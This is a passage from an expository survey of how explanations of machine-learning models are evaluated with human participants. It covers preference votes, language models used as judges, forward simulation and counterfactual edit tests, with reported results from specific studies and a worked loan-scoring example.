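Two of the three readers prefer the rule to the weights, two prefer the weights to the similar case, and two prefer the similar case to the rule. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each reader is consistent. No set of strengths in the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce this cycle. The model would give all three methods the same strength, as if no reader had a preference.

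A cycle can also arise by chance, or because people judge one pair on clarity and another on detail. If it persists as votes accumulate, the experimenter should report the pairs separately or look for groups of readers who want different things. Choudhury and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant because their pilot study had shown large differences between people. One participant ranked credit score second and education last among five possible changes to a loan application, while another ranked education third and credit score last.

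### What people have preferred

Selvaraju and colleagues' 2016 experiments with Grad-CAM, a method that makes heatmaps for image classifiers, became a model for later ones. In one experiment, 54 crowd workers saw a heatmap from each of two classifiers that had given the same correct label, and rated which classifier was more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2. One classifier was more accurate, scoring 79 against the other's 69 on a standard measure. Its average rating was +1.00 when the heatmaps came from an older method, Guided Backpropagation, and +1.27 when they came from Guided Backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM.

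Unlike an ordinary forced choice, this vote has a right answer, which is the more accurate classifier. But that classifier doesn't always have the more sensible-looking heatmap.

In another experiment, 43 workers saw a heatmap for one of the two objects in a picture and had to name the object. They were right 61% of the time with the combined method, 53% with an older method called Deconvolution and 44% with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Guided Backpropagation produces prettier pictures than Deconvolution, so people judging by looks could well have ranked it higher, even though it helped workers less.

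In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison, with 455 crowd workers and 4,970 votes. They trained a neural network for each of four tasks: recognising objects in small pictures, judging whether a tweet is positive, identifying spoken words and classifying heartbeats. Each question showed an input, the network's prediction and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. The table gives the percentage of votes that each method won when it was one of the two options. A dash means the researchers did not test the method on that task.

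| Method | Pictures | Tweets | Speech | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training examples | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Saliency maps | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |

This kind of win rate depends on which other methods a method is compared with. LIME won 47.7% of its votes on pictures, but if it did as badly against the similar examples as the other methods did on average, it won about 57% of its votes against everything else.

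Participants preferred the similar examples in three of the four tasks, although these don't show which features the network used. Heatmaps do show this, and Jeyakumar and colleagues suspect that some heatmap methods lost votes for faithfully highlighting features that participants didn't expect. For a picture of an airplane, a heatmap might highlight the sky because the network relied on it, while participants expected to see the airplane highlighted. The researchers inferred this from such examples and did not test it separately.

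Wiegreffe and colleagues compared explanations by GPT-3 with explanations that crowd workers had written for three existing datasets, using 250 questions per dataset and three votes per question. GPT-3 received each question with its correct answer and a few sample explanations to imitate. When the samples came from the datasets, GPT-3's explanations got 45%, 34% and 25% of the votes on the three datasets. When the researchers wrote better samples, GPT-3's explanations got 79%, 46% and 41%, the crowd workers' got 7%, 45% and 50%, and the rest were ties.

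This result is out of date as a measure of how well language models write, but the design still matters because studies of self-explanations often resemble it. GPT-3 had not chosen the answers it explained, so its explanations could not be accounts of its own reasoning. Wiegreffe and colleagues also had GPT-3 answer the questions unaided, and it got about half of the common-sense ones right. In a separate study, people rated its explanations about equally on most qualities whether or not it could answer the question, so readers could not have told from the explanations which answers the model would have given.

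*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) applies choice-based conjoint analysis, a method from marketing, to explanations. Researchers using this method vary several features of a product at once, ask people to choose between whole products and work out how much each feature contributed to their choices. Here the products were explanations, which differed in format (a counterfactual, a list of the factors that favoured the decision, or a list that also included factors against it), the number of factors (three or six) and how specific the factors were. A first study had 216 respondents and a second had 960.

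The analysis works like the Bradley-Terry model, except that an explanation's strength is the sum of the strengths of its features. For refused loans in the first study, giving six factors had an estimated strength of +0.46 and giving three had −0.46. An average respondent would therefore choose the longer explanation about 72% of the time if the two were otherwise alike.

Counterfactuals, which many researchers favour, did badly unless the decision was a refusal. When the bank had approved a loan for a laptop, the estimates imply that an average respondent would choose the two-sided list over the counterfactual 86% of the time. When the bank had refused it, the figure was 57%, too close to 50% to count as a preference. This makes sense, because only a rejected applicant has a use for advice on how to get a different decision. However, the respondents were imagining themselves as fictional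 customers, and the researchers had written the explanations to suit each story, so the results compare formats and don't depend on how any real model behaves.

More recent studies have used forced choice to check whether the formulas that researchers optimise match people's preferences. Programs that generate counterfactual explanations usually look for the smallest total change to the input. Choudhury and colleagues had 20 crowd workers choose between two counterfactuals for each of 20 rejected loan applications, and the workers picked the smaller change only about 64% of the time. The researchers had selected pairs on which two formulas disagreed, so the figure may not hold for ordinary pairs. In a second study with 41 participants, they fitted a formula that weights each kind of change by how hard the individual finds it and rules out changes beyond a personal limit. It predicted 84%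 of choices.

In the study of concept bottleneck models by Karadag and colleagues, three participants, mostly students, judged each of 900 pairs. They were unanimous on 31% of the pairs and split three ways, between the two models and a tie, on 12%. Pressing the four buttons at random would have produced 16% and 19%, respectively. The participants agreed more than they would have by chance, but any single vote was a noisy measurement. The overall ranking also differed from a ranking by accuracy. The model with the highest accuracy on one set of everyday images got the lowest score for its explanations, though that score came from language models standing in for the participants.

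### Language models as judges

Each new explanation method needs a new round of votes, so researchers have started to use language models as voters. Karadag and colleagues first gave five small open models the same screen that people had seen, with two explanations and four possible answers. Swapping the positions of the two explanations changed between 17% and 33% of the verdicts, depending on the model. They then had each model score one explanation at a time from 1 to 9, and added up the five scores for each explanation. The usual advice for human voters is the opposite, because people supposedly compare explanations more reliably than they rate them.

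The summed scores matched the human majority's choice in 71% of the pairs where people had a clear preference and in 83% where they were unanimous, compared with 50% for random ranking. With ties included, agreement fell to 57%, compared with 35% for random ranking. These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 1-to-9 scale that best matched these same votes. Larger models might do better.

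Whether 71% is good depends on how often people agree with one another. *MindTailor* (2026) compares against a 2023 study of chatbot answers, in which two people agreed 63% of the time, or 81% without ties. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 people compare written arguments. Its language model agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time. This comparison favors the language model, because a majority vote averages out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's choice. The study therefore also left out one person at a time, and estimated an 84% probability that the model matched the others at least as well as that person did.

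Agreement on material closer to AI explanations is in the same range. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) compares a language model's preferences with one person's on 100 pairs of short descriptions of a model's internal features. The two gave the same answer on 64 pairs and opposite answers on three. On the other 33 they differed in degree, often because the person judged the pair a tie. There is less evidence on material that requires expertise. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), language models judged whether extracted passages justified a prediction about a court case. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, and 30 documents were too few to estimate it precisely.

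LLM judges also favour text they wrote themselves, possibly because it is familiar to them, according to research summarised in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). An experimenter who compares self-explanations from several language models should therefore not use one of those models as the judge. Some judges give highly repeatable verdicts that barely correlate with people's, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Agreement among judges does not guarantee it either. Pairs of judges in *MindTailor* agreed 82% to 91% of the time when ties were left out, so several judges may make the same mistake.

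Training a judge on human answers makes it more accurate, but someone has to choose whose answers to use. Domnich and colleagues trained language models to predict whether the average rating of a counterfactual explanation was low, medium or high. Accuracy rose from 63% for the best untrained model to 85% after training, and the best trained model reached 81% on unseen explanations. Accuracy for four individual participants ranged from 66% to 90%. The researchers warn that developers could start to write explanations that score well with the judge instead of helping people.

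Even a judge that copied human votes perfectly would share their main weakness. Karadag and colleagues told their judges to consider "faithfulness", meaning whether the weights look plausible. The judges saw the image, the labels and the list of concepts, but could not check how the classifier had used them.

### Costs and failure modes

Forced-choice votes cost little to collect. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid participants $0.12 per pair, which took about 30 seconds to judge, so 750 votes cost $90 in wages. Rating a single explanation on seven questions took a minute and cost $0.25. Preparing the explanations can take more effort than collecting the votes, because a method with badly chosen settings loses unfairly. Jeyakumar and colleagues tuned each of their six methods, and found that LIME and Anchor produced different explanations of the same prediction on each run. For methods like these,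 the vote depends partly on which run the participants see.

Length is the easiest bias to remove. The conjoint study found that people preferred explanations with six factors to those with three, so a method could gain votes by listing more factors. Karadag and colleagues prevented this by showing at most five concepts for every model.

Fluency is harder to control. In the rating study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, whether people found an explanation acceptable correlated at 0.31 with its grammar and only 0.05 with whether it added anything new. In their forced-choice studies, they told participants to ignore small grammar and spelling mistakes, but an instruction can't stop people from finding well-written text more convincing. The look of a heatmap can have a similar effect. The students in *ShapBPT* said they preferred the new method because its presentation was clear and crisp.

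An experimenter can measure how much people favour explanations that match their own view by training a classifier to rely on something absurd, such as a watermark, and counting how often people choose a sensible but false explanation over the true one. The studies above did not include this check, so nobody knows how often people in them chose an explanation because of this bias.

Results also depend on who is asked. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes a survey in which students and university staff picked the best explanations of animal pictures. Those who had used explanation methods before tended to prefer a different method from those who hadn't. In the loan scenarios of Ramon and colleagues, people who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking preferred specific factors more strongly. The explanations people prefer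 may also differ from the ones that help them. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) reports that participants preferred explanations in words to decision trees but made more mistakes in a row when using the explanations in words.

Participants who can't judge the input are a particular problem. Jeyakumar and colleagues expected that few of their crowd workers could read a heartbeat trace, so they supplied the correct diagnosis in the attention checks for that task. The similar examples received 85% of the votes on that task, but this is weak evidence of what a cardiologist would choose.

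## Forward simulation with human participants

In forward simulation, participants study some of the target model's outputs, see explanations and predict the model's outputs on other inputs. The method relies on prediction being much harder than choosing between explanations for someone who has learned nothing about the model. For example, a crowd worker who can't read a heartbeat trace can still vote on two explanations of one, but would find it much harder to predict a classifier's output for the next trace.

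*Rules or Weights?* (2026), a user study of two kinds of explanation, writes the task as

p = f(x, g),

where x is the input, g is the explanation and p is the participant's prediction. The prediction can match the model's output, or it can match the output that the explanation implies. These are different targets. A participant who adds up LIME's weights perfectly will still be wrong about every record on which the weighted sum and the classifier disagree. Only a match with the model counts as correct, but an experimenter who records both kinds of match can tell whether participants misread a good explanation or followed a bad one.

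### The procedure

The version by Hase and Bansal has four phases. With the income classifier, they go as follows:

1. The participant studies 16 records, each with the person's true income bracket and the classifier's prediction, but no explanations.
2. The participant predicts the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new records.
3. The participant returns to the 16 records from the first phase, which now come with explanations.
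4. The participant predicts the output for the new records again.

The simulatability gain is the accuracy in the last phase minus the accuracy in the second. Participants never see explanations of the records they predict, and they can't look back at the studied records while predicting.

The instructions have to make clear that participants should predict the model's answer, not answer the question themselves. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, reports telling participants to give "the robot's answer" rather than their own.

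This design compares each person with themselves, which removes differences in skill between people from the comparison. But everyone studies the same examples again when the explanations are added, and then answers the same questions again, so some of the gain may come from practice. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object to the design for this reason in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, and give explanations to one group of people and none to another. That removes the practice effect but takes more participants to average out differences in skill. Another solution is to keep the four phases and add a group that gets the second study phase without explanations.

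### Four controls

Doshi-Velez and Kim's one-sentence description of forward simulation allows participants to score well in several ways without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal were the first to block four of these ways in a single experiment.

The most serious problem is leakage, in which an explanation gives away the answer to the test without conveying how the model works. LIME displays an estimated probability along with its weights, so a participant who sees "0.20" next to a test record can answer "at most $50,000" and ignore everything else. Colin and colleagues describe the extreme case, a heatmap method that encodes only the predicted class. It might colour the left half of every picture the classifier calls a wolf and the right half of every picture it calls a husky. Participants would soon predict every output correctly without knowing which parts of the picture the classifier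 uses. Showing explanations only for items outside the test set prevents this, because participants then have to apply what they learned to new items.

The baseline without explanations keeps researchers from crediting the explanations with what participants already knew or learned from the examples. If participants with explanations predict 80% of the model's outputs correctly, the explanations may have contributed 30 percentage points or nothing. The baseline has to include the same examples, so that only the explanations differ.

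When a test includes equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, people can't succeed by guessing the true answer. Hase and Bansal's income classifier was right about 83% of the time, so someone who judged incomes perfectly but knew nothing about the classifier would predict about 83% of its outputs on ordinary records, but only 50% on a balanced set. Hase and Bansal also balanced the two income brackets, so that always giving the same answer would score 50% too. However, participants see the classifier's errors about three times as often as its users would, so the score doesn't estimate how well people would predict its outputs in normal use.

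The last control is to require an answer on every item, which Ribeiro and colleagues had not done in their user study of Anchor. Suppose a rule covers 10 of 100 test records and gives the right output for 95% of those, while a set of weights gives the right output for 75% of all the records. If participants can skip records, they score 95% with the rule and 75% with the weights. If they have to answer every time, they guess on the 90 records that the rule doesn't cover, and their score with the rule drops to about 55%. Forcing an answer does hide whether participants know when an explanation doesn't apply, which is part of understanding it. Asking for a confidence rating with each answer would preserve that information.

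### Earlier forms of the test

The oldest experiment that Doshi-Velez and Kim counted as forward simulation had no separate explanations. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether the themes that topic models find in documents make sense to people. In these models, a topic is a list of words with probabilities. For each test, they took a topic's five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. They shuffled the six words and asked people which one didn't belong. For example, most people who see "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" pick "apple".

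A topic's score is the share of participants who find the intruder, and random guessing gives one in six. One topic from a set of newspaper articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" as the intruder, but it was one of the model's words for the topic.

A companion test, topic intrusion, showed participants the title and first sentences of a document and four topics, and asked them to find the one that the model had not assigned to it. Chang and colleagues ran both tests on three kinds of topic model, using about 8,400 newspaper articles and 10,000 encyclopedia articles. The kind that was usually best at predicting the words of unseen documents did worst with human participants. The test's design may partly explain this, because this kind of model is built to find topics that tend to occur together, and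 an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot.

The model determines the right answer in the intrusion test, but participants look for it using their own sense of which words go together, and they learn nothing about the model beforehand. A low score therefore shows that the model groups words differently from people, not that anyone explained the model badly.

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, came closer to the modern design. Their target model answered questions about pictures, and 280 crowd workers tried to predict its behaviour. Each worker saw 100 pictures with the same question, such as "What room is this?" During the first 50, some workers received feedback on the model's behaviour after each guess. Some also saw an explanation, which was either a Grad-CAM heatmap showing the parts of the picture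 and question to which the model gave most weight, or a chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without the answers themselves.

Feedback raised workers' accuracy at naming the model's exact answer from 21% to 51%. Some of the gain came from workers learning the model's tendencies, such as answering "no" to "Is it raining?" regardless of the picture. Always giving the model's most common answer to each question would have been right 31% of the time. Other workers only had to predict whether the model would be right, and feedback raised their accuracy from 63% to 76%.

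The explanations made no significant difference in either task. If everyone had received both feedback and explanations, with no baseline, researchers could have attributed the whole improvement to the explanations.

The heatmaps did contain some information about when the model would fail. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the failures, and it was right 73% of the time when given the question and the heatmap, compared with 65% when given the question and the picture. The network learned from thousands of heatmaps and the workers from only 50, so the workers may have seen too few to extract the same information. They may also have seen things that weren't there. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

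### Predicting the parts of a network

Researchers have also used prediction to test explanations of a network's internal parts. An image classifier contains thousands of units, each of which responds more strongly to some images than to others. One way to explain a unit is to show people images that activate it strongly. These can be ordinary photographs or synthetic images that an algorithm adjusts step by step until the unit responds as strongly as possible.

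Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw one set of reference images that activate a unit strongly and another set that activate it weakly. They then saw two new photographs, picked the one they thought activates the unit more, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

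Psychologists call this format two-alternative forced choice. Participants choose between two inputs, not two explanations, and the network's measured response determines which choice is right, so the task doesn't measure preference. Reference images that are attractive but mislead people will lower the score.

In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 92% with photographs as references, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50% with no references. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline for the more sophisticated synthetic images. A second experiment with 23 participants produced the same ranking. People with experience of such networks did no better than laypeople, which suggests that crowd workers are adequate for this task. With a single reference image instead of nine of each kind, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about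 65% for synthetic images.

These figures are close to the best that people can do, because Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by taking the two test photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's responses. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the easy version on nine image networks with more than 1,900 crowd workers. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all nine. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, even though some were much larger or had trained on 400 times as many images.

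For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the test photographs slightly less extreme, taking them from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses instead of the top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images. The test with the most extreme photographs therefore measures whether people can recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, but is weak evidence of whether they can predict its response to the ordinary images that make up nearly all of its input. In any forward simulation, a high score depends partly on how the experimenter picked the test items.

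### Heatmaps for whole predictions

Colin and colleagues returned to testing predictions of final outputs, with 1,150 crowd workers and six heatmap methods. They chose three pairs of classes, each representing a reason for wanting an explanation. The first classifier had learned to tell wolves from huskies by the background (snow or grass), so a heatmap could expose this bias. The second distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which laypeople can't do, so a heatmap could teach them how. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and a heatmap could show why.

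In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new images. Participants in the explanation groups saw heatmaps only while studying, which ruled out leakage. A baseline group saw no heatmaps. Another group saw heatmaps that marked whatever was visually striking, regardless of the classifier, to control for the possibility that having any heatmap makes people try harder. Each group had about 30 people. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

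| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Saliency | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad clearly beat the baseline on wolves and huskies. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients clearly beat it on leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The unrelated heatmaps made little difference on any of these tasks, so the gains didn't come merely from having a heatmap on the screen.

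The best method differed between tasks, so an experimenter who tested only one would have recommended the wrong method for the other. Saliency, which scores each pixel separately, was the weakest on wolves and huskies but among the best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse heatmaps like those of Grad-CAM suit a classifier that uses the whole background, while detailed ones suit a classifier that uses the veins and edges of a leaf.

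Their explanation for the foxes is that a heatmap shows which parts of the image the classifier used, but not what it detected there. Learning that the ears matter doesn't help someone who can't tell which ear shape goes with which fox. In support, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only three pairs of classes.

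Colin and colleagues also estimated how faithful each method was by removing the pixels it ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's score fell. The more faithful methods did not help people more, and if anything helped less. But the six methods also differ in how cluttered and detailed their heatmaps are, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness.

### How correct an explanation has to be

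Baer and colleagues isolated the effect of correctness by controlling how correct the explanations were. They had set the rule of their simulated classifier themselves, so they knew what a fully correct explanation would be and could make it less correct by an exact amount.

The inputs were wandering curves, each 200 points long. To each curve, the researchers had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that took up 15% of the curve's length. The rest of the curve had bumps of similar size, so the added peak or valley was hard to find by eye. A heatmap over the curve showed which part the classifier had supposedly used. In the fully correct version, the heatmap covered the added peak or valley. In the other versions, the researchers changed only the heatmap's position, shifting it sideways until it covered just 85%, 70% or 55% of the peak or valley.

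The 200 participants each saw one level of correctness. They predicted the class of 20 curves and learned the right answer after each one, then predicted 20 more without feedback. The heatmaps stayed on the screen during the test, unlike the explanations in the forward tests by Hase and Bansal and by Colin and colleagues. They didn't reveal the answer, because they showed where to look but not whether the bump there was a peak or a valley. Guessing would give an accuracy of .50.

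| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

Participants were about 15 points less accurate with heatmaps that were 70% correct than with fully correct ones, and 17 points less accurate with heatmaps that were 55% correct. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no detectable difference, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with anything from a 15-point drop to a 2-point rise. They interpret the results as a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors no longer matter.

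A simpler reading is that accuracy could not fall much further because most participants in the two lowest groups were probably guessing. Guessing on 20 questions produces scores with a standard deviation of about .11, and the standard deviations in these groups were close to that. On either reading, a heatmap that was 30% wrong was about as unhelpful as one that was 45% wrong. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the bad heatmaps merely failed to help or drew attention away from the right place.

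The averages don't show that some participants learned to predict the classifier while others didn't. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. Many of the others stayed near 10. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15. Less correct heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who learned, rather than making everyone slightly worse. An average of .690 describes neither group, so experimenters should report the distribution of scores along with the mean.

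It isn't clear why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. Some may have misunderstood what a heatmap is for. When asked what pattern the classifier used, 23 participants across the four groups described only the highlighting, not the curve beneath it.

Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 described the peaks and valleys. Another 9 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 2 reported no pattern. The link was stronger in the other direction, since 12 of the 14 people who described the rule correctly also predicted well. At 85% correctness, only 8 of the 17 people who described the rule predicted well. The other 9 may have known what to look for but had heatmaps that highlighted areas slightly to one side of it.

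Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heatmaps, people who gave higher ratings tended to predict the AI better, with correlations between .28 and .43. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero. Even with fully correct heatmaps, the ratings correlated with accuracy only among people who predicted well, though these subgroups were small. At full correctness, 59% of participants agreed that they understood the AI. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although almost nobody in that group could predict it.

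### Cost, memory and prior knowledge

Wages are usually a modest part of the cost. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3.00, or £600 in total, for a task that took a median of 12 minutes. Colin and colleagues paid $1.40 for five to eight minutes and estimated that testing one method on one pair of classes cost about $50. Chandrasekaran and colleagues paid about $3.44 for sessions that averaged 10 minutes when workers predicted failures and 24 minutes when they predicted exact answers. They could use each worker only once, because anything learned about the model would carry over to the next condition. Few crowd workers accept tasks that long, so recruitment was slow.

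Costs rise quickly when there are many things to explain. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They also discarded 43% of the 133,310 responses they collected, mostly because workers failed attention checks, worked implausibly fast or otherwise seemed careless.

Individual scores are noisy, so the number of participants matters. Luck could easily take a person from 14 correct answers out of 20 to 17. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points, assuming a standard deviation of 17.3 points. The split among people with fully correct heatmaps made the actual spread much wider. With that spread, a study would need about 125 people per group to have the same chance of detecting the 6.6-point gap in scores between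 100% and 85% heatmap correctness.

Adding participants can't make up for having too few test items. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a pilot on themselves and their lab colleagues. They decided that a difference of less than 10 points between networks would have no practical importance, and calculated how many units they needed to detect a 10-point difference. They settled on 84 randomly chosen units per network, with 30 people for each unit.

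Separating the explained items from the test items prevents leakage but makes participants rely on memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples once the predictions began, so a low score might reflect forgetting rather than a poor explanation. Colin and colleagues kept the five most recent examples on the screen during the test, and repeated one of them as a test item to catch participants who weren't paying attention. But visible examples also let people match a new image to the one it most resembles, without working out what the classifier uses.

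Prior knowledge is harder to remove. Balancing correct and incorrect outputs keeps people from gaining an advantage from it, but they still have to suppress what they know, and someone who is certain that an animal is a husky may find it hard to answer "wolf". Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by using leaves that few laypeople could identify, and Baer and colleagues by using curves that mean nothing to anyone. Such tasks isolate the contribution of an explanation most clearly, but they are also the least like the situations in which people use explanations. A cardiologist reading a heartbeat trace, for example, has years of experience, and might use it to notice that a heatmap highlights the wrong place or to come up with a convincing reason why it is right.

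## Asking people what change would alter the prediction

A participant can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about what the outputs depend on, as with the income classifier that seemed to rely on "husband" but used marital status. Counterfactual simulation directly tests the participant's knowledge of this dependence. On Woodward's account, an explanation has to supply this kind of knowledge. Researchers use two versions of the test, each with a different task for the participant.

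### Proposing an edit and predicting its effect

In the original version, the participant proposes the edit. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed for "related variants" without naming any. Most later studies use a variant in which the experimenter makes the edit and the participant predicts the model's output on the edited input.

Ready-made edits make answers easier to score, because the experimenter can run the model on all of them in advance and give many participants the same questions, each with one right answer. The experimenter can also control what score guessing would earn. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) chose edits so that half changed the output, which means always answering "no change" scores 50%. If participants propose the edits, the experimenter may have to run the model on a different edit from each participant,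 and the score for guessing depends on how easily the model's output changes.

After the switch, the test no longer required people to search for a change that would alter the prediction. Someone asked what a lender would decide if an applicant earned more already knows to think about income. To get the applicant approved, they would first have to work out that income is worth changing, and then by how much, as a rejected applicant must.

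Besides being convenient, ready-made edits can include changes that don't alter the model's prediction. A participant who proposes a successful edit shows that they know one thing that affects the prediction. They may still believe that several irrelevant things affect it too, and only questions about those things would reveal the mistake.

### An applicant for a loan

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score of

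3 × income + 2 × years − 4 × debts,

where "years" is the time in the current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 11. An applicant with an income of 2 units, 3 years and 1 debt scores 6 + 6 − 4 = 8, so the lender refuses the loan. The explanation lists the three contributions: +6 for income, +6 for years and −4 for debts.

A reader who knows the threshold can add these up and predict the refusal. The table shows what happens if the applicant's record changes.

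| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One more unit of income | 9 + 6 − 4 = 11 | Approved |
| One more year | 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 | Refused |
| Two more years | 6 + 10 − 4 = 12 | Approved |
| No debts | 6 + 6 − 0 = 12 | Approved |

One more unit of income changes the decision and one more year doesn't, but both features have the same contribution in the explanation. A reader who also has the record could recover the weights by dividing 6 by 2 and 6 by 3, but only if each contribution is a weight times a value. Another lender might give 2 points per unit of income plus a fixed 2, and 3 points per year minus a fixed 3. The applicant's contributions would still be +6, +6 and −4, but now an extra year would lead to approval and an extra unit of income would not.

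An explanation that listed the first lender's weights would answer the question. The applicant is 3 points short, and could make up the difference with one more unit of income, at 3 points per unit, or another year and a half, at 2 points per year.

### Scoring proposed edits

The basic score is the share of edits that work. In *Rules or Weights?*, which covers models with two possible outputs, an edit counts as correct if

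f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where f is the model, x the original input and x′ the edited one. With more than two outputs, the experimenter has to check that the edit led to the desired output and not just to a different one.

Counting only flipped predictions ignores partial knowledge. An edit that lowers a classifier's confidence from 97% to 60% counts as a failure, even though the participant found something that affects the prediction. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) therefore recorded both the share of predictions flipped and the average drop in confidence.

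The size of the edit matters because people can often flip an output by making a huge change. Raising the applicant's income from 2 to 10 gets the loan but doesn't show that the participant knows how much income was needed. A common measure adds up the absolute changes to all the entries, so one more unit of income has size 1 and two more years have size 2. But this arbitrarily treats a year and a unit of income as equally large. Dividing each change by how much that entry usually varies between applicants would make the comparison fairer.

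People who understand a model well may still make large edits. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, gave 42 people a digital pen and eraser and asked them to correct handwritten digits that a classifier had misclassified, such as a 5 labelled as a 3. People made meaningful edits that were larger than necessary and brought the digit closer to a typical 5. Changing a few pixels that nobody would notice can be enough to flip an image classifier's prediction, so penalising large edits would penalise people for making visible corrections.

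Realism needs its own check. For images, one measure that Delaney and colleagues use requires two neural networks that learn to reproduce pictures, one trained only on 5s and the other only on 3s. The score for an edited image is

(error of the network trained on 5s) / (error of the network trained on 3s).

A score below 1 means that the edited image resembles a 5 more than a 3. For text, Arora and colleagues wrote rules that allowed participants to rephrase hotel reviews or change irrelevant details, such as replacing "My husband and I" with "We", but not to change what a review conveyed about the stay. A program discarded reviews that participants had almost completely rewritten or cut by half, and the researchers read the rest.

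When many edits would change the prediction, the experimenter can accept any of them but needs to know how often people would succeed without an explanation. Suppose participants may change one entry in the loan application by one step, up or down. Two of the six possible edits lead to approval (adding one unit of income or removing one debt), so choosing at random would succeed 33% of the time. Anyone who knows that lenders like high incomes and steady jobs and dislike debts would rule out three of the six edits, and choosing at random among the rest would succeed 67% of the time. The experimenter can measure this baseline directly with a control group that sees no explanations.

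### Experiments with ready-made edits

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used ready-made edits to find out what makes a logical explanation hard to use. Their explanations were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. An example of such a rule is that if the weather is rainy and the customer is grumpy, the system recommends dairy or vegetables. The customers were aliens, and each question concerned a different alien, so participants couldn't rely on what they knew about people's tastes. In parallel experiments, the system recommended medicines for aliens' symptoms.

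Participants answered three types of question with the rules in front of them:

- Simulation: choose a recommendation that fits the rules, given three facts about the situation.
- Verification: say whether a given recommendation fits.
- Counterfactual: say whether changing one of the facts would alter whether the recommendation fits.

The researchers varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10), the number of terms in each rule's conclusion (2 or 5) and how often the same conditions recurred. They also added one, three or five intermediate concepts, which they either named and defined separately or spelled out within the rules. Of the 900 people they recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and took part without long interruptions.

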